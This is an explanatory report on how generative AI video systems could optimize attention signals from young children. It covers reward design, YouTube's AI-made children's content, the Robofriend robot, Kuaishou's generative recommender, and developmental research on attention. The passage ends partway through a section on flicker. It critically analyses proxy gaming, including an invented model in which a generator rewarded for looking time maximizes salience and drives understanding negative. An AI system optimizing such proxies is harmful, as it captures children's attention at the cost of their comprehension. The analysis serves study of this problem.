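# Which attention signals from young children may generative media optimize?

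## The question and the background it needs

Generative media are videos, stories and speech that an artificial intelligence (AI) model makes on request, quickly and very cheaply. Young children already watch a lot of AI-made video, much of it on YouTube, and the same technology could adjust a programme while a child is watching. To do that, a system needs to measure the child's response. For children under about seven, the most readily available measures are whether the child looks, stays and sits still.

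Suppose a three-year-old is watching a generated story about a lost dog. After two minutes, she looks away at a toy on the floor, and the tablet's camera detects the change. The system could add a flash and a sound, which would probably make her look back. Alternatively, it could simplify the story, in case she has stopped following it, or stop playing it.

The system's choice depends on its reward, the number its designers have set it to raise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flash gains 40 more seconds of looking on average, a simpler story gains 25, and stopping gains none. A system rewarded for seconds of looking will learn to flash. Now suppose the designers instead reward a correct answer to a question about the dog, and that 30 per cent of children answer correctly after a flash and 60 per cent after the simpler story. The system will then learn to respond to the same look away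 by simplifying the story. It won't learn to stop under either scheme, because stopping brings no reward. If the designers want a tired child to be able to leave, they have to provide for that separately, for instance by capping the length of a session.

David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, quoted an old saying, "what gets measured gets designed for", in Brookings' *Behind the Screen* (2026), a panel discussion on AI-made video for young children.

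### Terms

The flash works by attentional capture, in which a striking sight or sound draws attention regardless of its meaning. But when a child keeps watching to find out where the dog went, her interest or her understanding of the story guides her eyes. A camera may record the same steady gaze in both cases.

Very young children's attention is easy to capture. Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician at the University of Michigan, told the Brookings panel that young children are especially weak at regulating their attention, so whatever is flashy and new attracts them. In her clinic, infants look straight at a new object, take it in and move on, a habit that helps them learn. She said that a video full of flashy effects can exploit this habit, making children stare a lot but engage only shallowly. This is a clinician's judgement, not an experimental result.

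Formal features are the elements of a programme's presentation, such as cuts, pace, movement, music and sound effects, as opposed to its content. The flash is a formal feature, unlike the lost dog, which is content. Formal features can support a story as well as interrupt it. *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, an American series for preschool children, uses repeated songs and long pauses so that viewers can keep up.

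Comprehension here means what a child can show they understood by answering, pointing, retelling or using it. The definition is deliberately strict so that a designer has something to check. It leaves out whatever a child may have understood but cannot yet express, which is a real loss with babies.

Checking comprehension takes effort, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure. Looking time is the obvious proxy because a device can log it all day without asking the child anything. But a system that works to raise looking time can do so without improving comprehension, for example by showing a flash that adds seconds of looking.

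A signal can enter such a system in several roles:

- A **target** is a quantity that earns the system reward when it rises.
- An **input** is a signal that the system responds to without earning any reward for raising it.
- A **limit** is a bound that the system must respect while it pursues its target.

How a system uses an attention signal matters as much as which signal it uses. A child looking away can be a useful hint that the story has become too hard, provided the system isn't rewarded for preventing it. If the system is instead optimized for unbroken looking, it learns from the same camera feed to keep the child watching.

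### Three age groups

Attention and the understanding of video change so fast in children under seven that a single rule would fit few of them. Three age groups are enough for most decisions, though the boundaries are approximate and some children cross them early or late.

Sights and sounds mostly determine what children under 18 months pay attention to. Babies gain some control over their attention from late in the first year, but it is weak. They also show little sign of connecting one shot of an edited video with the next, so they probably see a cut as one more new sight. They are still a large audience. The Express Tribune, citing the Pew Research Center, reported in December 2025 that 60 per cent of American parents with a child under two say the child regularly watches YouTube, and a third say the child watches daily.

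Between 18 months and 3 years, children begin to follow short, familiar sequences and to respond to whether a video makes sense. They still tend to learn less from a screen than from a person who shows them the same thing, and anything striking easily distracts them. Many have too few words to answer questions, so comprehension tests have to rely on pointing or imitation.

From 3 to 6 years, children can increasingly keep a simple goal in mind, follow a plot across cuts and say what happened. By preschool age a child can learn information from technology, the researcher Lauren Girouard said in PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026). But a four-year-old who could follow events shown in order can get lost when a video jumps in time or changes viewpoint without explanation. Ellen Doherty of Fred Rogers Productions, which makes *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, told Lajka in *How generated AI videos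 are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* that the show's pace suits a child "who does not have cinematic language yet". She meant the conventions film-makers use in editing to show viewers where and when they are.

The developmental psychologist Rachel Barr told Lajka that short clips move too fast for children under five and are usually too brief to hold a meaningful plot. Few studies have tested short-form video on children this young.

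### Choosing videos and making them

Until recently, a system that responded to its viewers could only choose among things that people had already made. A recommender, the software that fills a YouTube feed, ranks existing videos and shows the ones it predicts a viewer will watch. It cannot offer a slow, clear version of the lost-dog story, or one with a flash every four seconds, unless somebody has already made it.

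A generator can make either. It can keep the plot and change the cutting, voice or brightness, or keep the style and rewrite the plot. Lowenstein hopes for benign uses such as stories that teachers adapt to each child's reading level, or good programmes in dozens of languages. The same flexibility also makes capture more efficient. A recommender can detect that children keep watching a certain video, but a generator that varies one feature at a time can identify which features keep them watching and use more of them.

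Many producers now work somewhere between the two. They generate videos in bulk, upload them, let the recommender sort them and make more of whatever did well. Children's responses shape the next video, but only as a total over thousands of viewers. In the example of the three-year-old, one child's response changes what that child sees next, within seconds. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system measures a viewer's response and uses it to choose or make what comes next.

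### AI-made children's video in 2026

The mass production of children's videos with AI is well documented. *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a YouTube channel, Jo Jo Funland, that had posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, about 50 a day, whereas *Sesame Street* has published about 3,900 in its 20 years on the platform. One of the channel's songs about riding in a car has the line "Red means stop, and green means right", and its cartoon children travel without seatbelts. Carla Engelbrecht, a children's media designer whom Sullivan interviewed, says people behind such channels often use AI for every step, from the theme and script to the publishing schedule.

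Observers also report that producers select content by views. Radesky described tutorials in which YouTubers tell beginners to make videos of this sort at scale, since something will trend. In *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) described accounts that keep trying new covers, characters and scenes and use view counts to find what the recommender favours. Neither Radesky nor 张 says how many channels work like this. The practice is probably common, because it costs little and the reward is obvious.

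It is harder to say how much of this video reaches children. The best-known figure comes from Lajka's February 2026 investigation for *The New York Times*, which reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. Over several weeks, the reporters opened a private browser, played videos from popular children's channels such as *CoComelon* and *Bluey*, and scrolled through the recommended Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, after a *CoComelon* song, more than 40 per cent of the videos appeared to contain AI-made images. The reporters checked each video by hand for YouTube's own label and for visual errors such as distorted backgrounds, and used an AI detector as a further check.

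So the 40 per cent describes a single session, not the 1,000 videos. The AI clips ran to about 30 seconds at most, which suggests that the session covered a few dozen videos. The session shows that a feed can fill up with AI-made video straight after an ordinary nursery song, but not how often that happens.

On 1 April 2026 the American advocacy group Fairplay sent an open letter to the heads of Google and YouTube, signed by 135 organizations and 102 individual experts. Its press release, *YouTube* (2026), repeats the 40 per cent figure for videos recommended after popular preschool shows but does not mention that it came from a single session. The release also says that 21 per cent of the Shorts recommended to new users contained "AI slop" (low-quality, mass-produced AI material). That number comes from the video-editing company Kapwing and covers new users in general, not children specifically.

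The letter asked YouTube to label all AI-made videos and to keep them out of both YouTube Kids (its separate app for children up to 12) and the "made for kids" videos on its main site. It also asked the company to stop recommending AI-made videos to anyone under 18, to let parents turn them off, and to end all investment in AI-made video for children. Google had just invested $1 million in Animaj, an AI animation studio whose audience includes toddlers.

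YouTube had already cut five channels off from advertising income and blocked them from YouTube Kids after the *Times* sent it those channels as examples. It also removed three realistic AI videos from the app. *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026) reports that YouTube responded to the letter by saying it limits AI-made content in YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels", lets parents block channels, and requires creators to disclose realistic AI content. YouTube said it was developing labels for YouTube Kids but gave no date.

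The disclosure rule has a large gap because it exempts clearly unrealistic content, including animation, which is much of what small children watch (The Star, *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos*, 2026). Fairplay added that many of these children cannot read a label anyway.

In May, YouTube began to automatically label photorealistic AI video that its systems detect. For animated video, the disclosure is in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) states that a label alone does not change how the site recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. A label can therefore help parents, but it does not change the reward for holding a child's attention. *AI content to be automatically labeled on YouTube* (2026) reported that the automatic labels would not extend to YouTube Kids.

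Other measures do affect channels' revenue. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported in June that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to identify slop. In July, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026), the company stated explicitly that channels which upload large amounts of low-quality, repetitive or emotionally manipulative video cannot earn advertising revenue. McClure (2026), in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*, noted in August that YouTube still welcomes AI-made video that follows the rules.

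Parents still could not block AI content on YouTube in November, when *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) reviewed their options. They can set a supervised child's daily time on the Shorts feed to zero, using a control that YouTube announced in January in *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026), but this removes good and bad Shorts alike.

In this reporting, people generate content in bulk and a recommender sorts it by what large numbers of viewers watch. That is cruder than monitoring an individual toddler and remaking the programme to suit, which none of the reporting describes. The tablet camera in the example of the three-year-old is hypothetical.

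Established studios and new companies are also adopting the same tools. Moonbug, the studio behind *CoComelon*, has told its artists to start experimenting with AI while keeping a "human in the loop", according to gen-ai.news' *Cocomelon's Studio Tells Its Artists to Start Experimenting With AI* (2026). In October the entrepreneur Kobs (2026), in *We've raised $8m to use generative AI to save our kids*, announced funding for Giant, which he presents as a rescue from YouTube. Neither company has said it will tune programmes to a child's gaze. But a company that ran both the generator and the player could connect the two without YouTube's recommender, so the lack of reported cases in 2026 is weak evidence about later years.

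## Tracing how viewers' responses reach the generator

Tuning a programme to its viewers takes four steps. Someone measures how viewers respond, turns the measurements into a score, changes the programme in a way that should raise the score, and shows the new version to see whether the score rises. Television producers did this by hand for decades. Software took over much of the measuring once viewing moved online, and a generator can now make the changes.

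### Producers with clipboards and dashboards

The Children's Television Workshop was using children's responses to guide production before its preschool series *Sesame Street* first aired in 1969. Its head of research, Edward Palmer, wanted to know which moments of a film held a four-year-old's attention and which lost it. Four-year-olds are poor at explaining this, so he put a slide projector next to the television. Liukas's *How to get to Sesame Street* describes this "distractor", which showed a new colour picture every seven and a half seconds, perhaps a building, a rainbow or an Escher drawing, while an assistant recorded which screen the children were watching. Each new slide gave the children another reason to look away, so the record showed, almost moment by moment, how well the programme kept their attention despite the distraction.

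When the producers tested full episodes on preschoolers in the summer of 1969, the children watched the Muppets, but their attention drifted during the street scenes, which had only human actors. Psychologists had advised the Workshop to keep puppets and people apart, in case children confused fantasy with reality. To hold the children's attention, the producers set that advice aside and reshot the scenes with two new Muppets, Big Bird and Oscar the Grouch, rather than speeding up the editing.

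According to Liukas, the Workshop released new episodes only when they scored more than 90 per cent attention against the slides. Her account is second-hand, and the first season had 130 hour-long episodes, so the researchers are very unlikely to have tested every one. The figure was more likely a standard for the material they sampled.

The assistant's record, like a camera's, could not distinguish interest in Big Bird from a reaction to a loud noise. But the Workshop also checked what children learned. It wrote its teaching goals as things a researcher could watch a child do, such as reciting the alphabet. Its researchers later added letter-recognition tests. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), these supported the earlier results and gave more insight into what children knew than their behaviour alone. The reference article *Sesame Street* reports that children stayed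 interested in the story during a set of programmes about space, and afterwards knew more about how long it takes to reach the moon and what astronauts wear there. With results on both attention and learning, the producers had a chance of noticing a segment that held children's attention but taught them nothing.

*The Great Distractor* (Bridle, 2021) connects the Workshop's projector with later children's media. Half a century after the projector, *CoComelon*'s studio, Moonbug, was using a similar device called the Distractatron, which *The New York Times* described in May 2022. MDLinx's *This top 10 kid’s show actually hurts development*, drawing on that report, describes a small screen beside the main one that plays uninteresting everyday scenes of about 20 seconds each. Researchers noted when a child's eyes left the programme for the small screen. *‘CoComelon’ turns to UCLA to prove its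 videos aren’t addictive* (2026) summarizes the *Times* report as saying that the purpose of testing on children was to make the shows as attention-grabbing as possible.

The Distractatron's dull scenes make it a little different from Palmer's test. A child who turns towards an Escher drawing may simply like the drawing, whereas one who turns towards an everyday scene has probably lost interest in the programme. The Distractatron is therefore good at detecting weak moments, but it doesn't show how to fix them. An editor who adds a sound effect at each one may score as well as an editor who rewrites the scene.

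Online, a producer can run the loop without meeting a child. Kidscreen's *How Little Baby Bum inspired a music-driven biz* describes how the makers of Buster, a cartoon bus, analysed viewing across YouTube's whole children's and family category. They made Buster yellow because yellow buses drew noticeably more engagement than other buses. They also identified diggers as a subject with little competition, because the few videos about them had disproportionately many viewers. A yellow bus is harmless, but the producers didn't need to know why children preferred yellow, and the same analysis would have supported adding a shriek or a flash if those had drawn more engagement.

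Moonbug has since added a very different check, a set of learning principles for its preschool shows. In 2023 it recruited the Center for Scholars & Storytellers, a think tank at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to write them, and it began to use the findings in late 2025. Tubefilter's *Moonbug’s UCLA partnership will bring more “child development research”* (2026) reported the partnership in April, and Moonbug published the principles in June.

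In this loop, the feedback comes from specialists' judgement instead of children's viewing. The Center for Scholars & Storytellers' *Building Learning Principles for Preschool Video* describes months of interviews with Moonbug's staff, an advisory council of academics and industry veterans who gave notes on selected episodes, and a review of existing research. Yalda Uhls, the Center's founder, said in Variety's *Cocomelon Aims to Debunk ‘Addicting’ Concerns With Learning Principles* that her team had scored several pieces of Moonbug's content from zero to two against research-based criteria, and that most of it got a one.

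In its published framework, Moonbug (2026) tells writers to put the lesson in the main plot, explain it in speech and clear pictures as well as song, and minimize distractions and tangential songs. At key moments, characters should speak to the viewers and pause for them to respond. These practices would help a child follow a story, but the framework sets no limit on cutting, even though Uhls said in *‘CoComelon’ turns to UCLA to prove its videos aren’t addictive* that preschoolers struggle to learn as much from video with frequent cuts. She also said that the Center found no harm to their attention span, and described the research on whether rapid cuts harm children as fairly inconclusive.

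Learning consultants are supposed to join a show at the start and review it at least three times between script and final cut. The Center for Scholars & Storytellers acknowledges that Moonbug does not yet do this on every show. In Moonbug's announcement, Uhls said that a real measure of success would be how consistently the principles shape the company's work. That would show whether Moonbug was following the advice, but not whether the advice was working. Testing that would require showing the episodes to children and asking them questions, and neither the framework nor the Center's account of its process includes such a test.

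The two documents also don't mention the Distractatron. If Moonbug still uses it, some episodes will hold children's attention but do badly with the consultants, or the reverse, and the company has to decide which result counts for more. A human editor can settle such conflicts case by case, but the designers of an automated loop have to settle them in advance, when they write the reward.

### Software that chooses the next step

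*Robofriend* (Glanz, Karpas and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot built for less than $500 to read to small groups of children in daycare. It is a metre-tall teddy bear with a screen in its belly and a camera in its nose. People record the story beforehand, typically one page of a picture book at a time, and software controls almost everything else. After each page, the software chooses whether the bear praises the children, mildly tells them to pay attention, asks a question about the story, moves its head and arms, or simply continues reading.

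The bear uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and comes to favour the ones that earn the most reward. The reward for each page is:

reward = α₁ × gaze − α₂ × movement − α₃ × noise + α₄ × change in noise + rule term

The α's are weights, for which Glanz and colleagues give no values. To measure gaze, the software takes the cosine of the sideways angle between each child's line of sight and the camera. A child looking straight at the bear scores 1, and a child looking 60 degrees to one side scores 0.5. The software then averages the scores of all the faces it can detect. Movement is the sum of how far each face has shifted between one video frame and the next. Noise is the sound level at the bear's microphone, a proxy for how much the children are talking to one another. The rule term steers the bear towards sequences of actions that its designers consider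 acceptable. For example, the bear should not ask two questions in a row, but it should ask one eventually.

Small choices in a formula like this can have odd results. Suppose two children face the bear and a third, who is bored, looks 60 degrees away. The gaze score is (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 0.83. If the bored child wanders off, the camera finds only two faces and the score rises to 1. The software counts faces, but the reward doesn't use the count. The formula also ignores the vertical angle, so a child can score 1 while staring at the floor in front of the bear. Because the formula adds the change in noise, a positive weight on that term would reward the bear when the room gets louder.

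The larger problem is that the reward measures something far from the project's purpose. Interactive storytelling by a person seems to help young children's language and thinking, and Glanz and colleagues wanted to know whether a robot could do the same. They made attention the robot's goal but acknowledge that they could not measure it directly, so they used gaze, stillness and quiet instead. Because the reward subtracts movement, it treats a still child as an attentive one, which is doubtful at this age. Children's answers to the bear's questions might have brought the reward closer to measuring understanding, but the bear only pauses after a question and does not try to detect the answer.

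The paper has no outcome data. Glanz and colleagues mention a preliminary evaluation at a daycare centre but give no results, and they leave the study of children's reactions to future work. It is therefore unknown whether the bear held children's attention or taught them anything. Robofriend does show that a small team could build a closed loop around young children with cheap parts and existing software.

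A loop can also use the brain's response instead of behaviour. Throm and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 61 infants while showing them faces that ranged in small steps from each infant's own caregiver to a stranger. After each face, software measured a brain wave associated with attention and chose the next face, searching for the one that produced the strongest response in that infant.

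The method is called neuroadaptive Bayesian optimisation. The software keeps a running estimate of how strongly the infant would respond to each face in the range, and of how uncertain each estimate is. It then picks a face that either has a high estimated response or would greatly reduce the uncertainty. Each response improves the estimates, so the software can skip most of the faces that are unlikely to matter. This keeps the experiment short, which is useful because babies do not sit through long ones.

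The software predicted an optimum for most of the infants. Across the whole group, however, responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces did not differ, because different infants favoured different faces. This suggests that a system adapting to one child could discover attractions that a producer relying on group averages or view counts would miss.

This was a research study using images the scientists had prepared, and no toy or tablet records a baby's brain waves. But the search procedure needs only a number after each picture, which a camera that tracks looking could supply. A strong response to a face, however, is not evidence that the baby learned anything from it.

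### Software that makes the next video

Robofriend and the infant experiment could choose only from material that people had prepared. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with more than 400 million daily users, now generates some of its advertising instead. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which the company released in June, describes a system that predicts what a viewer would respond to and then makes it. The system serves a general audience, not children, but it is the most complete example so far of the loop that a children's service might copy.

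The system describes every existing video with separate codes for content, meaning the things and topics in it, and for what the engineers call creative attributes, meaning its style, rhythm and atmosphere. During training they penalize overlap between the two kinds of code, so that the system can alter a video's manner and leave its subject alone. Making a new video then goes as follows:

1. A recommendation model looks at the viewer's profile and history and predicts the codes of a video that would suit this viewer, in about a tenth of a second.
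2. A language model turns the codes into instructions for each shot, including camera movement and pacing.
3. Software agents plan the pictures, add speech and music, and finish with subtitles and effects, which takes about three minutes.

A three-minute wait is too long for a viewer who is about to leave, so Kuaishou makes videos in the background and stores them. If the right one does not exist yet, the viewer gets the nearest match and the system queues the missing video. The viewer's response still affects what the system makes, but not within a few seconds.

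Much of what the creative codes describe would count as formal features in a children's programme. A system with separate codes for them can learn that a viewer responds to a quick rhythm whatever the topic, and then apply that rhythm to any topic.

The reward decides what the system will do with that ability. With the symbols simplified, it is:

R = F − a × max(0, A₀ − A) − q × max(0, Q₀ − Q)

F is user feedback, A measures how well the video matches the viewer's predicted interests, and Q measures the quality of its pictures, sound and effects. A₀ and Q₀ are minimum scores for A and Q, and a and q set the size of the penalty for falling below them. If the minimum for quality is 0.7, a video that scores 0.5 loses 0.2 × q, while a video that scores 0.9 gets no more reward for quality than one that scores 0.7. Once a video meets both minimums, only user feedback can raise its reward.

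The system therefore optimizes for user feedback, with interest alignment and quality as soft limits. A video that misses a limit loses reward, but good feedback can still make up for the loss. To control this, the system adjusts the penalties according to how far its videos fall short.

The feedback consists of clicks, likes, saves and purchases. Real responses are sparse and slow to arrive, so Cheng and colleagues add estimates of engagement from the company's ranking models. Toddlers rarely give likes, save items or buy anything, so a children's version of this system would have little to use in place of F except actual or predicted watch time.

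In live tests, the full system raised advertising revenue by 1.87 per cent over a strong recommender that chose among existing videos. Cheng and colleagues credit the gain to personalized generation, but by their own figures only about half came from it. Giving the recommender the new codes while keeping the existing videos raised revenue by 0.90 per cent. Adding generation and its reward training raised revenue by roughly another 0.96 per cent. That is a lot of money for a company of Kuaishou's size, but it suggests that made-to-order video is only modestly more effective. Revenue also reflects clicking and buying, so it is a poor measure of how much longer people would watch.

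Even the quality standards would need rewriting for small children. Cheng and colleagues judged the finished videos with a scoring guide that favours a strong hook, pacing without redundant segments and no dead air. These criteria are reasonable for an advertisement, but in a preschool programme they would count against the repeated songs and long pauses of *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood* and the pauses for an answer that Moonbug's framework recommends.

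### An invented example of a proxy failing

A proxy that works fairly well for choosing among existing videos can fail badly when the system can make new ones. A small model with invented numbers shows how.

Give every video a clarity, c, for how easy it is to follow, and a salience, s, for how strongly its sights and sounds draw attention. Let the two always add up to 1, so that more of one means less of the other. Suppose that children respond like this:

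looking = 0.4c + 0.6s

understanding = c − 0.5s

Since c = 1 − s, looking equals 0.4 + 0.2s and understanding equals 1 − 1.5s. Raising salience therefore increases looking a little and reduces understanding a lot.

| Salience (s) | Clarity (c) | Looking | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.20 |
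| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.50 |

If a recommender maximizes looking and no video in its pool has a salience above 0.4, it picks a video with a salience of 0.4, where looking is 0.48 and understanding is 0.40. The child understands far less than with the best video for understanding, but still understands some of it.

With the same objective, a generator that can make any video pushes s all the way to 1. Looking rises by a quarter, to 0.60. Understanding drops to −0.50, which in this model means the child ends up more confused than if she had not watched. The designers have not changed the objective, and the new system looks like an improvement on their dashboard.

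The result depends most on the assumption that salience draws more looking than clarity does, 0.6 against 0.4. If the two numbers were swapped, the system would go to s = 0 and understanding would be perfect. The size of the gap doesn't change where the generator ends up. With 0.51 against 0.49 it would still reach s = 1, for a barely noticeable gain in looking. In real children the balance probably differs between a baby and a five-year-old, and only measurements can establish it.

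The result also depends on the model's straight lines, which make the tenth flash as effective as the first. If children tired of flashes, looking might instead follow 0.4 + 0.2s − 0.25s², which peaks at s = 0.4, and the generator would stop there, exactly where the recommender did.

The rule that clarity and salience add up to 1 is also a simplification, since a real programme can have both a clear plot and a striking sound at the moment that counts. If a video could have any amount of both, a system rewarded when children look would push both to 1, because clarity also attracts some looking. Understanding would then be 0.5, which is better than the recommender's 0.40 but half of what the same clear story would achieve without the added salience.

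The 0.5 penalty for salience matters less. Understanding would fall even without it, from 0.60 to zero. With the penalty, it falls from 0.40 to −0.50, where the negative value indicates confusion.

Only the pool's ceiling of 0.4 protects the child from the recommender, and that ceiling is not guaranteed to stay in place. Producers who upload generated videos in bulk and make more of whatever does well can raise it with every batch. A recommender would then reach the same result as the generator, but more slowly.

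Limits like Kuaishou's would not prevent it either. A video with s = 1 could still be about a lost dog, as the child's viewing history predicted, and have sharp pictures and well-matched sound, so it would pass on both interest and quality. To stop the slide, the designers would have to cap salience or add understanding to the objective.

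## What cuts, pace and sound do during and after viewing

The invented model used a guess that striking sights and sounds draw slightly more looking than a clear story does. Psychologists have studied the real balance since the 1970s, usually by leaving a child in a room with a television and some toys and timing each look at the screen. Preschool children in these rooms look at the screen about 150 times an hour, and each look lasts 13 seconds on average, according to *Children's Attention to Television*, an overview by Daniel Anderson, a University of Massachusetts psychologist who led much of this research. That comes to about 33 minutes of looking per hour. The research suggests that looks start, continue and end for different reasons, which a device that logs only total looking time cannot distinguish.

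### What starts a look

Children who aren't watching the screen can still hear it, and changes in the sound reliably make them look back: a new speaker, a sound effect, applause, a peculiar voice, a child's voice, or the start of music. Movement at the edge of a child's vision can also prompt a look, as can seeing another child turn towards the screen.

These looks usually begin with an orienting response, the body's automatic reaction to something new. The child turns towards it and her heart slows for a few seconds. Either the lost dog's bark or a meaningless whoosh can trigger this response.

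Children also seem to monitor the soundtrack while they do other things. Anderson describes an experiment in which Rolandelli and colleagues (1991) asked children to press a button whenever the sound became distorted. They pressed it just as quickly when they were looking away as when they were watching. A noise could therefore have the same effect as the flash in the example of the three-year-old, even after she had turned to her toys.

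Preschoolers start looking at a programme at very similar points, and these points become more similar as children get older. The points at which they look away vary more from child to child. A producer can probably learn from a small test group which sounds will make most children look back at the screen, but predicting when a particular child will look away requires data on that child.

### What holds a look and what ends it

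Once a child is looking, she quickly judges whether the programme is for her. *Attentional Inertia in Children's Extended Looking at Television* (Richards and Anderson, 2004) gives the examples of a puppet with a peculiar voice, which suggests that it is, and a man talking seriously at a desk, which suggests that it isn't. If she stays, her interest in the content takes over from the orienting response. She looks away when a segment finishes, something in the room distracts her, she gets bored, or she no longer understands.

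Cuts, movement, child characters and puppets tend to keep children looking. Children tend to look away during long zooms and when men appear or speak. Anderson suspects that much of this reflects content, since most men on television appear in programmes for adults. Familiar men in children's programmes, such as Fred Rogers, are less likely to make children look away.

The Massachusetts researchers also put cameras in family homes, where viewing is less artificial than in a laboratory. Schmitt (1995), in *Infants' visual attention to form and content features of television*, analysed seven to ten days of recordings for each of nine infants aged 9 to 21 months. For every feature she calculated an attention ratio:

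attention ratio = A ÷ (A + B)

The ratio is A / (A + B), where A is the percentage of looking time when the feature was present and B is the percentage of non-looking time when it was present. If there was movement for 60 per cent of the time a baby was looking and 40 per cent of the time she was not, the ratio for movement would be 0.6. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that looking was unrelated to the feature. The infants looked more when there was movement, singing, children, puppets or animals, and less when men appeared in adult programmes. Schmitt's list of features that went with more looking does not include cuts.

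In home recordings that covered a wider range of ages, Schmitt, Anderson and Collins (1999) found that cuts and movement were the formal features most consistently related to looking. After accounting for content, they found no evidence that children looked more at animation than at live action. But cuts may matter less to the youngest viewers. Levin and Anderson (1976) showed *Sesame Street* to 70 children aged one to four, and neither cuts nor animation affected looking before age three.

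All these results are correlations. Editors cut to something they want the viewer to see, so a child who keeps looking after a cut may be responding to the new picture rather than the cut. Anderson, Lorch, Field and Sanders (1981) separated the two in an experiment by playing preschoolers *Sesame Street* segments with the shots in random order, or the speech backwards or in a foreign language. The usual visual and sound features remained, but the children looked much less.

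In terms of the invented model, the experiment lowered clarity and left salience roughly unchanged, and preschoolers looked substantially less. Clarity therefore does more to keep them looking than a producer who focuses only on flashes might expect. The experiment doesn't show whether adding flashes and noises, as a generator would, could have restored the lost looking.

### Attentional inertia

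The longer a child's look at the screen lasts, the harder it is to break. Anderson, Alwitt, Lorch and Levin named this attentional inertia in 1979, after filming three- and five-year-olds watching *Sesame Street* in a room with attractive toys. More than half of the looks ended within three seconds, but those that lasted beyond about 15 seconds were hard to break.

| Seconds since the look began | Observed chance that it ends | Looks left out of 100 | Chance in an invented mixture |
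|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.57 | 43 | 0.56 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.34 | 28 | 0.36 |
| 6 to 9 | 0.24 | 22 | 0.25 |

The invented mixture in the last column shows that this pattern can appear even if no look ever becomes harder to break. The mixture starts with 60 glances, each with an 80 per cent chance of ending in every three-second interval, and 40 looks at something interesting, each with a 20 per cent chance. These chances never change, but the glances end sooner and leave the more durable looks behind, so the average chance of ending falls almost exactly as it did among the real children. Nearly 300 children individually showed the pattern, so it does not come simply from averaging restless children with calm ones, but a single child can still have both kinds of look.

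Stronger evidence comes from experiments that interrupted children. Anderson, Choi and Lorch (1987) showed *Sesame Street* to three- and five-year-olds while a beep occasionally announced a slide on a second screen to one side. Children who had been looking at the television for more than 15 seconds were less likely to turn towards the slide, and slower when they did, than children who had been looking for less time. Lorch and Castle (1997) had preschoolers press a button whenever they heard a signal, and the children responded more slowly during long looks. Heart rate also falls further as a look goes on. Even so, these differences could partly reflect how interesting the programme was at the time.

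Anderson and Lorch (1983) tested whether inertia depended on the content by examining looks that continued from one segment into an unrelated one, for example from a film about buffaloes into an animation about the letter H. Among five-year-olds, looks that had lasted five seconds when the segment changed continued for about 18 more seconds on average, while looks that had lasted a minute continued for about 40 more seconds. Interest in the first segment could not explain that difference, although a child's mood might.

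Children also show inertia when they don't understand what they are watching. Three-month-olds show it during a film they cannot follow, and older infants show it with random computer patterns set to sounds. Until 18 months, the infants in that experiment looked no more at a children's film than at the patterns. Children show much the same inertia when they play with toys, so it is not specific to screens or a sign that something is wrong.

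A system rewarded for children's looking would gain most by adding something striking in the first few seconds of a look, when the child is most likely to look away. Once the look is established, inertia may carry her into the next segment whether or not she is following the content. Autoplay could benefit from the same inertia because it starts another video without a pause.

### What children learn about formal features

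Jerome Singer argued in 1980 that visual change and movement hold children's attention by reflex. That would not explain why children paid less attention to shuffled and backwards versions of *Sesame Street*. Anderson and Lorch argued in 1983 that children look mainly to understand, but this does not explain why cuts and movement consistently draw their attention.

Aletha Huston and John Wright proposed that very young children respond to formal features because they are striking. In their account, children learn with experience what the features usually signal and begin to use them to decide what to watch, so whether a feature is striking matters less on its own. For example, children learn that a silly voice means something for children is on, and that a change of music means a new segment is starting.

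Valkenburg and Vroone (2004) observed 50 children aged 6 to 58 months at home as they watched a tape with parts of the news, *Sesame Street*, *Teletubbies* and *The Lion King II*. Applause and visual surprises particularly attracted the infants. They attracted the older children too, but those children's attention depended more on content, such as letters, numbers and meaningful dialogue. This shift towards content began between 18 months and two and a half years. The results also fit the idea that children pay most attention to things slightly beyond what they already know, so a programme can lose a child's attention by being too easy or too hard.

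Schmitt's recordings fit the account less well. She compared her nine infants with nine children aged two and three, and found that most features were related to looking in similar ways in both groups. Only attention to animation and violence rose with age. But with only 18 children, she could easily have missed a gradual change.

Alwitt, Anderson, Lorch and Levin (1980) found that three-year-olds looked more at commercials than at programmes, while four-year-olds looked less and five-year-olds less still. Perhaps the older children had learned that lively sounds and pictures don't always lead to anything interesting.

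If Huston and Wright are right, getting older does not fully protect children from having their attention captured. A five-year-old may ignore a flash but still turn to a puppet's voice, because puppets have usually been worth watching. A generator can add the voice to content that isn't worth watching, and the voice might hold her attention for some time before she learns to ignore it.

### Flicker in free and paid programmes

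A computer can now measure flicker, one part of a video's visual salience, without anyone watching the video. In *Learning with Limited Attention*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, Shepherd (2026) compared the flicker of preschool videos from three kinds of source: ad-supported videos from popular YouTube Kids channels, paid programmes from services such as Netflix and Disney+, and public programmes from PBS, the American public broadcaster. She cut out opening songs and end credits, and recorded the YouTube videos through a premium subscription so that advertisements would not affect the results.

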